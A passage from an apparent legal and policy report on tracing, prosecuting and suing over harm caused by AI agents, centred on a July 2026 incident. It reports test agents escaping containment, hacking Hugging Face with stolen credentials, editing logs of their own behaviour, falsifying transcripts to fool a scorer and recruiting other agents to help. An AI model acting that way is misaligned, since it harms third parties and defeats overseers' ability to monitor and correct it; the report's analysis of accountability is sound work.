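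An ID shows who owns an AI agent, but not what the owner allowed it to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues address this by extending the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. In their design, one digital token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records the powers the user gave the agent and the limits on them. A hotel can then refuse a booking for 40 rooms from an agent whose token permits one. If the hotel accepts, a court can see that the user never authorised the other 39. This helps with the hardest part of attribution, which is distinguishing a user who asked for too much from an agent that exceeded its instructions.

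Harm is still hard to trace through long chains of agents. *AI Identity* (April 2026), a review, found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish. An agent ID, like a number plate, is also of little use without a register that links it to an owner. Chan and colleagues leave open whether such a register should exist and who should be able to search it.

Privacy is a serious objection to a register. If every agent's actions led back to a named person, a leak could expose that person to harassment, and an employee might hesitate to use an agent to report wrongdoing. Attackers could use the same information to find valuable targets. Chan and colleagues reply that the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when needed, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. They also accept that identity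 binding won't suit every use. Requiring it seems sensible for an agent that moves money but unnecessary for one that compares insurance policies.

A second objection is that criminals will not register. They can steal IDs, and an agent that enters through a security flaw presents no ID. In July, the agents used stolen Hugging Face credentials and gave malicious files innocent descriptions. A register would probably not have helped Hugging Face identify them.

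But most drivers keep their plates on, and companies with customers and a reputation would probably keep IDs on their agents. These operators are also the most likely to be deterred by the threat of damages. To encourage others to use IDs, websites could refuse agents without one or offer a separate entrance where identified agents are allowed to work faster. Such measures depend on wide adoption, since an ID is useful only where others recognise it. They also would not stop an agent that can pass for a human visitor.

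### Agents as separate legal entities

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that linking agents to people, which they call "thin" identity, is necessary but not enough. Punishing an owner achieves little if the owner took reasonable care and still could not predict what the agent would do. They want the law to be able to penalise the agent directly, as it can penalise an employee as well as an employer. This requires "thick" identity, a way of sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever caused the harm.

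One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Its official acts would need a digital certificate that only it possessed. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, anything done with the certificate would be traceable to them.

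The A-corp's money is supposed to produce thick identity. Suppose an A-corp runs an online shop and has $2 million to spend on computing power. If one of its agents breaks into a rival's server and the A-corp has to pay $1 million in damages, it can buy only half as much computing power to pursue its managers' goals. According to Arbel and colleagues, the managers would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals, and would keep checking on them. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

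This might work for a shop, where an agent needs a certificate to sign contracts, but it fits the July attack badly because an agent can break into a server without one. The agents in July were also surprisingly willing to give up their own interests. METR describes "recruiters" that persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The threat of penalties on individual instances would probably not have restrained them. Arbel and colleagues could answer that the penalty should therefore fall on the group, but this group formed within hours and had no property to lose.

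The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Requiring identifiable owners reduces that danger. This requirement also helps attribution more than any other part of the proposal, and legislators could adopt it without letting AI systems control property.

### Logs and reasoning records

A claimant needs a record of what happened as well as an identifier that shows where to look. The EU AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically once its rules for them take effect. Both the provider and the organisation using the system will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A developer's internal test of a model's hacking skills would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Six months is also short, since a victim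 may take longer than that just to discover the harm.

The July inquiry suggests that useful logs would record the time of every action, which OpenAI's transcripts did not, and would be inaccessible to the agents. Many agents found and edited logs of their own behaviour, but this did not affect METR's evidence because a different mechanism had recorded the transcripts.

Preserved reasoning is especially valuable. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act, and the investigators learned from these texts that agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. They found no case of an agent disguising its reasoning to fool the scorer. METR suspects that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If developers rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, models might learn to write it while still doing the same things. Even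 now, the text may not reveal everything that drove an action, so a court should treat it as evidence, but not proof, of why an agent acted.

Storage is cheap, so companies have little reason to object to the cost of keeping these records. At five million tokens each and about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The main expense is reading them. Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because an agent's logs may contain its customers' letters, passwords and medical details. A duty to keep the logs therefore needs strict limits on access.

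### Incident reports and independent investigators

A victim that can't trace an agent may still learn whose it was if the law requires the developer to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in a Lawfare analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the July Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require leading AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack fits none of these three.

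The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test had not been designed to make them do so. They were more doubtful about catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

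They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The falsified transcripts that METR described a month later strengthen the case for deception, although the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not a person. The doubt about catastrophic risk remains, and it exposes a flaw in the rule, since a developer has to judge how alarming an incident is before it must give anyone else the information needed to make that judgment.

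OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that OpenAI's duty to do so was uncertain in the EU too. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", but legislators didn't adapt the definition when they added the rules for such models. The closest category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

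The Act may also not apply to a model that has never been on the EU market, such as the prototype behind most of the attack. The duty had a firmer basis because the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

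LawAI, a research institute where Arnold works, wants California to make any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, whether or not it causes harm. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they think matters for public safety, public health or national security. They would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years, and the state could compel records and testimony. To keep the cost down, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company in an emergency could send a short notice first and a full report later.

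The power to compel evidence would matter most for the final step of attribution. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR entered OpenAI by invitation and accepted limits on what it could examine. A public investigator could ask who had read the earlier warnings and who had approved the test.

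### When a record becomes evidence

All these measures create documents that a claimant or prosecutor could use, so a developer may prefer not to create them. California's lawsuit already relies on incidents that OpenAI itself reported. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to look less carefully for risks if the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment and nothing requires that assessment to be thorough. METR, an outside investigator, says it was conscious that it might discourage other companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, though it stands by its conclusions.

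One answer is to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, as LawAI recommends, so that ignorance would itself be a breach. Another is to make reporting safer. In aviation, people who report some kinds of incident are protected from sanctions, and LawAI suggests that Europe could do something similar for AI. US law also bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a suit for damages, although they may use the facts its investigators collected.

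Full protection from sanctions would weaken deterrence, because a developer could take a reckless risk and avoid punishment by promptly reporting it. The rule on accident reports seems better because it protects the official findings but lets the victim prove the case with other evidence.

The size of the damages can also encourage reporting. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent did $20 million of harm and expects that outsiders have a one-in-four chance of tracing it. If it reports the incident, it pays $20 million. If it says nothing, it expects to pay $5 million on average. An extra penalty of $60 million for concealment would make the two choices equally expensive, since a one-in-four chance of paying $80 million also comes to $20 million. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would add the same amount in punitive damages for a developer with a three-in-four chance of escaping liability.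 A developer that reported the harm would have no chance of escaping liability and would owe only compensation.

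## What criminal law can charge: the AI system, its user or the company

Once investigators have traced a harm, a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge the AI system, the user who gave it a task, or the company that built or ran it. To convict any of them of a serious crime, the prosecutor normally has to prove both a prohibited act and mens rea, a guilty state of mind. With AI agents, the two tend not to occur together, because the software carries out the act, such as breaking into a computer system, while the user and the company's staff have something else in mind.

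### Charging the AI system

In "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" (2010), the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy described three ways of applying criminal law to AI. One treats the AI as an innocent instrument, like a child whom a thief sends through a window, so the programmer or user who intended the crime is guilty of it. Another covers programmers and users who did not intend the crime but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. They can be guilty of offences that require only negligence. If they were planning a different crime, they may be guilty of the unplanned one too.

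Under Hallevy's most controversial model, prosecutors would charge the AI itself. He argued that a machine can take in facts and pursue aims, and that the law requires nothing more for knowledge and intent. He also adapted human punishments to machines, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with a period out of use. Only this model would allow a charge against an AI agent that caused harm when no human was at fault.

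The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch later examined whether punishing AI would be worthwhile. They compared AI systems with companies, which also have no minds of their own. Courts convict companies by attributing employees' mental states to them, and could develop a similar legal fiction for AI. A conviction would publicly condemn the harm, and it might deter the people who make, own or use AI systems, since they would lose a valuable asset. Abbott and Sarch still opposed punishing AI, because it would require radical legal changes and could be costly. They thought modest changes to the crimes that people can commit, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better.

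Deterring the AI itself looks harder still. An operator can replace a deleted agent in seconds with another copy that has the same tendencies and no memory of the deletion. In July about 1,200 agents ran on just two models. If a court had ordered OpenAI to delete the agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, the other copies would have been no safer. Only the developer could change the model, and a court can give the developer a reason to do that without prosecuting the AI.

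Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) that AI systems have little to lose by harming people if humans can already switch them off or retrain them at will. If an AI system could own property, make contracts and sue, they argue, it would gain from peaceful trade, and a court would have something to take away. Their argument assumes that the system has goals that outlast a single task. The threat of losing property might restrain a future system that runs a business for years, but it probably would not have restrained the agents in July, which were only pursuing a better test score.

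A cruder proposal, which does not depend on what an AI system values, is to make it illegal for anyone to run a convicted model or its close relatives for a fixed period. A commenter suggested this under the online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*. The developer would also have to show that retraining had made the model safer. The ban could deter developers because it would reduce their income, and it would also cover models with published weights. Another commenter objected that a business could lose its product because a stranger had given the same model a peculiar prompt.

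In the July case, the deterrent effect of such a ban would have depended largely on whether GPT-5.6 Sol or later models counted as relatives of the research prototype behind most of the attack. A ban on the prototype alone would have been trivial, because it had no customers and OpenAI had already deactivated it. A ban that extended to Sol could have been severe, because OpenAI was selling that model to the public.

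### The user who asked for something lawful

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent hires people through a freelance website and sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, which the user is shocked to discover. Krook finds nobody who is clearly guilty. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were helping with. He also mentions a milder, real case in which an Alibaba agent began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked.

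The old criminal law doctrine of innocent agency covers people who commit crimes through somebody who doesn't know what is going on. In the English case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. US federal law has a similar rule for anybody who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if he did it himself.

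A user who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account fits this doctrine easily, with the agent in the wife's position. The pyramid scheme doesn't fit, because innocent agency attributes an act to a person who already has a guilty mind, and the user who only asked for money doesn't have one.

The doctrine also protects many of the people an agent hires. In another of Krook's examples, an agent planning a terrorist attack pays different people to get fertiliser, a backpack and tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and reveals nothing about the plan. A worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking questions faces more legal risk, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

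A user's liability also depends on what she knows. When the shopkeeper told her agent to raise her profits and it broke into a competitor's server, she may only have been naive. If she reads about the break-in and gives the agent the same instruction and tools the next day, she is knowingly taking a risk, which is recklessness.

Recklessness is enough for some crimes, but often not for hacking. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes unauthorised access a crime only if the person intends to gain access and knows that she has no right to it. If the shopkeeper is virtually certain that her AI agent will break in again, a jury may infer that she intends the break-in. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will, she is reckless but probably not guilty of that offence.

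Sometimes the user plans a small crime and the agent commits a larger one. Krook writes that the user would share the guilt if he foresaw that a larger crime of the same kind was possible. That was the English rule until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is evidence of intent but cannot replace it. A fraudster whose agent unexpectedly turns to blackmail therefore has a better defence than Krook suggests.

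To close the gap, Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, with separate offences for people who deliberately bypass a model's safeguards. This would discourage careless instructions only if users can recognise them. "Make me lots of money" sounds reckless to someone who has heard about the pyramid scheme, but even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "Find me a cheaper supplier" could lead an agent to break into a server. Punishing users makes most sense when they have ignored a warning or given an agent access it didn't need, since they could have avoided those mistakes.

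### The July attack under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US hacking statute contains several offences. The simplest is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information by doing so. A more serious one is intentionally gaining unauthorised access and recklessly causing damage. The July attack satisfies all but one of the elements of these offences, but neither offence can be established without the missing element.

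| Element | What happened in July 2026 | Could prosecutors prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer used in interstate or foreign commerce | The agents entered the servers of Hugging Face, which serves customers over the internet | Yes |
| Access without authorisation | They used stolen credentials and ran their own code | Yes |
| Information obtained | They reached internal datasets and several service credentials | Yes |
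| Damage to data or systems, for the more serious offence | They planted malicious files, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets | Perhaps |
| Loss of at least $5,000, for a felony charge of causing damage | Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems | Very likely |
| Intentional access by a person or company | No known employee ordered the break-in or knew of it at the time | Not on the public evidence |

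The agents first had to escape from OpenAI's own test. According to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), they used a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server through which other machines download software. The escape took place on OpenAI's equipment, so the clearest unauthorised access began at Hugging Face.

Former prosecutors disagree about how much the missing intent matters. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". In the same article, published in the Los Angeles Times, Kiran Raj doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intentions to its developer.

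On the hacking statute, Raj seems to have the better argument. The offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access, and the recklessness applies only to the damage. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's server to read emails and carelessly crashes it would be guilty. A company that carelessly lets an agent escape has not intentionally accessed anything, even if the agent then crashes the same server.

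Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case: the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, but that is not the same as deliberately avoiding the facts. An email telling engineers not to open the reports of earlier escapes would be much stronger evidence of wilful blindness.

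The known timeline also helps OpenAI. If its first internal alert came only after the attack had peaked, nobody at the company watched the break-in and let it continue.

A case is different when a company intends its agent to enter someone else's system. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, partly under the same statute, over an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity could hardly deny that it wanted the agent to use Amazon. The argument was about whose authorisation counts, because the customers had given permission and Amazon had not.

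### Why a company needs a guilty employee

A company can form intentions only through people, so courts need a rule for deciding whose intentions count. US federal courts use respondeat superior, under which a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The company can be guilty even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the conduct. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to help with a test, prosecutors could have charged both the engineer and OpenAI.

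The English rule is narrower. Slabe explains that prosecutors there must generally show that a senior manager committed the offence while acting within the scope of their authority, so a junior engineer's break-in would not be enough. Both countries' rules require a human with a guilty mind, so an AI agent cannot meet the requirement.

American law makes it difficult for a company to disown its software. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't excuse itself by comparing its agent to a disobedient employee. But calling the agent an instrument doesn't prove that anyone meant to use it for a break-in, which a prosecutor would have to show if the crime requires intent.

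Prosecutors might instead try to combine what several employees knew. One engineer may have known that agents had escaped before, and another may have known that the next test would use the same equipment. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add up employees' knowledge in this way. Courts have been far more reluctant to combine different people's states of mind into an intention, which the hacking statute requires.

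Criminal liability is easier to establish when somebody dies, because recklessness can be enough for homicide. Just Security compares three such cases. In one, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. In another, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

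The third defendant, Marjorie Knoller, owned two powerful dogs that killed a neighbour in San Francisco. The dogs had been out of control or threatened someone about 30 times, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of murder. California's Supreme Court later held that she was guilty of murder only if she had known she was endangering someone's life.

Knoller's case would be a useful precedent if an escaped agent disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient died. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, and prosecutors could use such a history much as Knoller's prosecutors used the 30 incidents with the dogs. They would have to show that the earlier escapes made a death foreseeable, which may be difficult if most were minor. The same history would not prove intentional access if the next agent only copied some files.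 Developers are therefore more likely to face criminal charges after a death than after the lesser incidents that could have warned them.

A developer is even less likely to be guilty when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. To be guilty of aiding the customer, the developer must intend to help, and knowing that some customers are criminals is usually not enough. In 2014, US prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several public bodies had warned the company. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

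Staff at the advertising site Backpage, by contrast, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached the advertisers. Two officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more. A developer that sells everyone the same model resembles FedEx, but one that adapted a model for fraudsters would look much more like Backpage.

### What prosecutors have said and opened

Federal officials have given developers little reason to expect charges over an accident. FBI director Kash Patel wants to pursue people who build models to commit crimes, and he told Congress that the bureau could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. His remarks do not cover the July attack, in which no criminal had altered anything.

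Attorney General Todd Blanche said that regulating AI was not on his department's agenda, but that it would look into any crime committed by people in the field. When the Associated Press reported these remarks in September, the FBI had not announced any investigation into the escaped agents. In Becker's terms, a developer would have put the probability of a federal conviction close to zero.

The states have been more active. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced her criminal investigation on 18 November. According to NDTV, she said her office was examining whether companies were breaking state law on an ongoing basis. She had been in contact with Arizona banks but would not name them, and the only AI company she named as under investigation was OpenAI.

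Florida's criminal inquiry began after a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 and prosecutors reviewed his conversations with ChatGPT, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had widened an existing investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges before he brought a civil suit on 1 June. The suit now also cites the break-in at Hugging Face.

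A person who encourages a killer can be guilty of the killing. Krook cites an English case in which the court said that even replying "oh goody" to a man who has just announced that he will kill the speaker's wife could be enough. But the speaker must mean to encourage him, and it would be hard to prove that OpenAI meant to encourage a gunman. In September 2026, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which suggests he doubts that existing law is enough.

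California has investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the resulting lawsuit is civil. Before suing, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about cybersecurity incidents. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models even "during model testing and development". His office can pursue that claim in civil court without proving that anybody intended the attack.

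### Counting the agent's conduct as the company's

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule that a company can act only through people. He argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from its conduct, courts should treat that conduct as the company's own, much as they do with an employee's. A court could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

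Slabe calls this an elegant repair but sees several difficulties. The company's precautions would have no bearing on its guilt, even if its containment were excellent. Prosecutors might also struggle to establish a pattern. About 700 agents took part in the July attack within a few days, and a court would have to decide whether that was a pattern or one event.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI benefited. The agents were trying to trick its scorer, and a corrupted test is of little use to the company running it. OpenAI could compare the agents to employees who falsify sales figures to win a bonus, which harms the employer more than it helps. Prosecutors might reply that the company wanted agents that would pursue high scores, and that these agents did so.

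*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* makes a similar proposal: courts would ask whether the AI system had the necessary intent and, if so, convict whoever deployed it. One commenter replied that a dog's owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but that the law should not treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author thinks an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog.

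Another commenter said that even a break-in by an employee would probably not have led to charges against OpenAI, because Justice Department guidance discourages prosecuting companies for isolated misconduct by junior staff.

If so, treating agents as employees would expose the company to no more risk than it already faces from its human staff. It would also remove a deterrent that human hackers face, the threat of going to prison and losing their jobs.

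### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a new offence instead, modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if somebody associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company charged had both developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. They would not have to prove that the AI system, or anybody else, knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it was careful.

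OpenAI both developed the agents and deployed them in its own test, so the first dispute would be over the damage threshold. If legislators borrowed the $1 billion figure from the state reporting laws, the July attack would fall far below it. A $5,000 threshold would probably cover the attack, along with many trivial accidents.

The outcome of the trial would then depend on OpenAI's precautions. The company would have to explain the disabled filters, the shared server and the warnings in the preceding weeks. It could answer that nobody can measure a model's full hacking ability with the filters on, and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. METR's inquiry did not cover whether these safeguards were adequate, but under Slabe's offence OpenAI would have to defend them in public.

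The offence applies only to a company that both developed and deployed the system, so it would not cover a bank that let another company's model run unsupervised, and it might not cover a contractor that misconfigured a test. Slabe's American precedent is also weaker than it first appears. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 under a law against wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, whereas Slabe's offence doesn't require wilfulness.

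Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the offence would work mainly by changing how companies behave. Companies might respond by improving their containment, or by producing documents that make it look adequate. To encourage better containment, courts would have to examine how a precaution worked in practice.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators or developers from committing or attempting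 hacking offences.

The bill would remove the main obstacle in the July case, which is the need to show that a person intended the break-in. Prosecutors would instead have to show that OpenAI knowingly ran the agents, which nobody disputes. As a developer, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, because it was testing how well they could do it. The argument would be about recklessness and safeguards.

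It is less clear whose recklessness would count, since the law does not attribute a state of mind to an AI agent. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley refers to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", so he probably means the operator's recklessness. The "reason to know" standard for developers is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a serious crime. Murphy says the bill could send the heads of AI companies to prison, though executives' personal liability raises separate questions.

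| Rule | What prosecutors would have to prove about July | OpenAI's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking statute | Somebody intended the unauthorised access | Nobody did |
| Diamantis's proposal | OpenAI controlled the agents and benefited, and their conduct reveals a guilty state of mind | The agents were cheating OpenAI's own test |
| Slabe's offence | OpenAI's agents caused harm above the threshold | OpenAI proves that its precautions were reasonable |
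| The bill, for operators | OpenAI knowingly ran the agents and was reckless | It did not realise that the test could leak |
| The bill, for developers | OpenAI had reason to know of the hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Prosecutors have not proved that the safeguards were unreasonable |

The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so none of these changes could apply to what happened in July. In future cases, the burden of proof may matter as much as the definition of the offence. Experts will often disagree about whether a safeguard was reasonable, because there is no settled standard for containing an AI agent. That disagreement would help the defendant under the bill but the prosecution under Slabe's offence.

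The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. RedState, a conservative news and opinion site, said it was unlikely to advance so late in this Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Objections to new crimes

A conviction condemns a company only if people believe that the company did something wrong. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for this reason, and notes that the US Supreme Court has largely limited it to regulatory offences with modest penalties. The offence he proposes faces a milder version of the same objection, because a court could convict a careful company that kept poor records and so failed to prove its care.

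A conviction does not always bring a heavy penalty. The California utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment started. The maximum fine was about $3.5 million, while its settlement with wildfire victims was worth $13.5 billion. A criminal court can also put a company on probation or restrict its products, but Florida is already seeking restrictions on OpenAI's models in a civil case. New offences would therefore need substantial fines, or conditions that a civil court could not impose, to add much deterrence.

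RedState also warns that liability would discourage AI development. The danger is greatest for safety research, because a developer that tests its model for hacking skills learns what could later make it liable, so it might prefer not to run the test. The bill limits the advantage of not testing by covering what a developer had reason to know, but a small company could still plausibly claim ignorance. Slabe's defence might work better if courts treated thorough testing as evidence of due diligence.

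A properly contained test attacks only computers whose owners have agreed to it, so it would break none of these rules. The extra cost would come mainly from preventing escapes. Some developers might still abandon useful tests because they couldn't be sure of containing them, and for the most dangerous models that may be the right decision.

The remaining objection is that a strict law could slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because US prosecutors would find it much harder to reach a Chinese developer with no American staff or assets. At Hawley's hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay competitive, and RedState describes the two countries as in a kind of cyber-arms race. How much the law would slow American companies is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic had already lost weeks of work to their own pauses after agents escaped, and better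 containment might have avoided some of that delay.

RedState compares the bill to making carmakers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison fits a developer whose customer deliberately misuses a model, and the failed prosecution of FedEx suggests that such developers already have considerable protection. The comparison does not fit what happened in July, because OpenAI had built the agents, was running them itself, and had turned off some of their safeguards.

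## Suing for damages: what the injured must prove

A company that loses money because of an AI agent can sue for damages without proving that anyone meant to harm it. Suppose a retailer buys an agent from an AI developer and tells it to find cheaper suppliers. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's servers to read its prices and corrupts its order database. The wholesaler spends $1 million on repairs and loses $2 million in profits while its systems are down. It has no contract with the retailer or the developer, so it would mostly rely on tort law, the part of civil law that covers injuries between people who may never have dealt with each other.

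Tort law offers the wholesaler three main routes.

| Route | What the wholesaler must prove | Who holds the main evidence | What care it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed it a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused a loss that the law compensates | The developer and the retailer | Precautions that a court can examine |
| Product liability | The agent was a product with a defective design or warning, and the defect caused the loss | The developer, although outsiders can test a product that is on sale | Safer designs and clearer warnings |
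| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Running such agents is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the loss | Whoever can trace the agent, since nobody's care is in dispute | Any precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids, including not running the agent |

Others besides the wholesaler may have claims. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* lists employees, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders if the company's value falls. Customers might sue the wholesaler for poor security, and the defendants could then bring claims against one another.

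### Negligence

Duty is probably the easiest part of a negligence claim to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that US law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers.

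The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover the profits they lost when a leak from the Aliso Canyon gas storage facility drove local residents away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. The agent corrupted the wholesaler's own database, which gives the wholesaler a better claim, although courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. A shop that ran out of stock while the wholesaler was offline would probably get nothing.

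The hardest element to prove is usually breach, the failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $3 million loss, and a human approval step would prevent it. The expected loss is $60,000 a year, so by his test a developer that refused to spend $40,000 a year on the approval step would be careless.

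Courts seldom have figures as neat as these, so they look at safety laws, expert opinion and what other companies in the industry do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that ignoring an industry standard is strong evidence of negligence, but obeying regulations is usually not enough to escape liability. Two years before the attack on Hugging Face, they imagined a developer whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment. They thought existing law could plausibly make that developer liable.

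The wholesaler would need to know what the developer knew about the risk and what safeguards it had in place. In Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), the security executive Jack Nelson also identifies these as the main questions. The developer holds nearly all of that information. American claimants can demand documents and question staff under oath before trial, a process called discovery, but their case must first be plausible enough to survive an early request to dismiss it.

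California's attorney general found it hard to get such information even with official powers. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. A wholesaler with a $3 million loss could easily spend much of that trying to learn more.

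Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who won without showing what the staff had done wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows when people are careful. A court may be reluctant to draw the same inference when an AI agent escapes from a sealed test, even if the developer had sole control of it, because nobody yet knows how often agents escape from carefully run tests.

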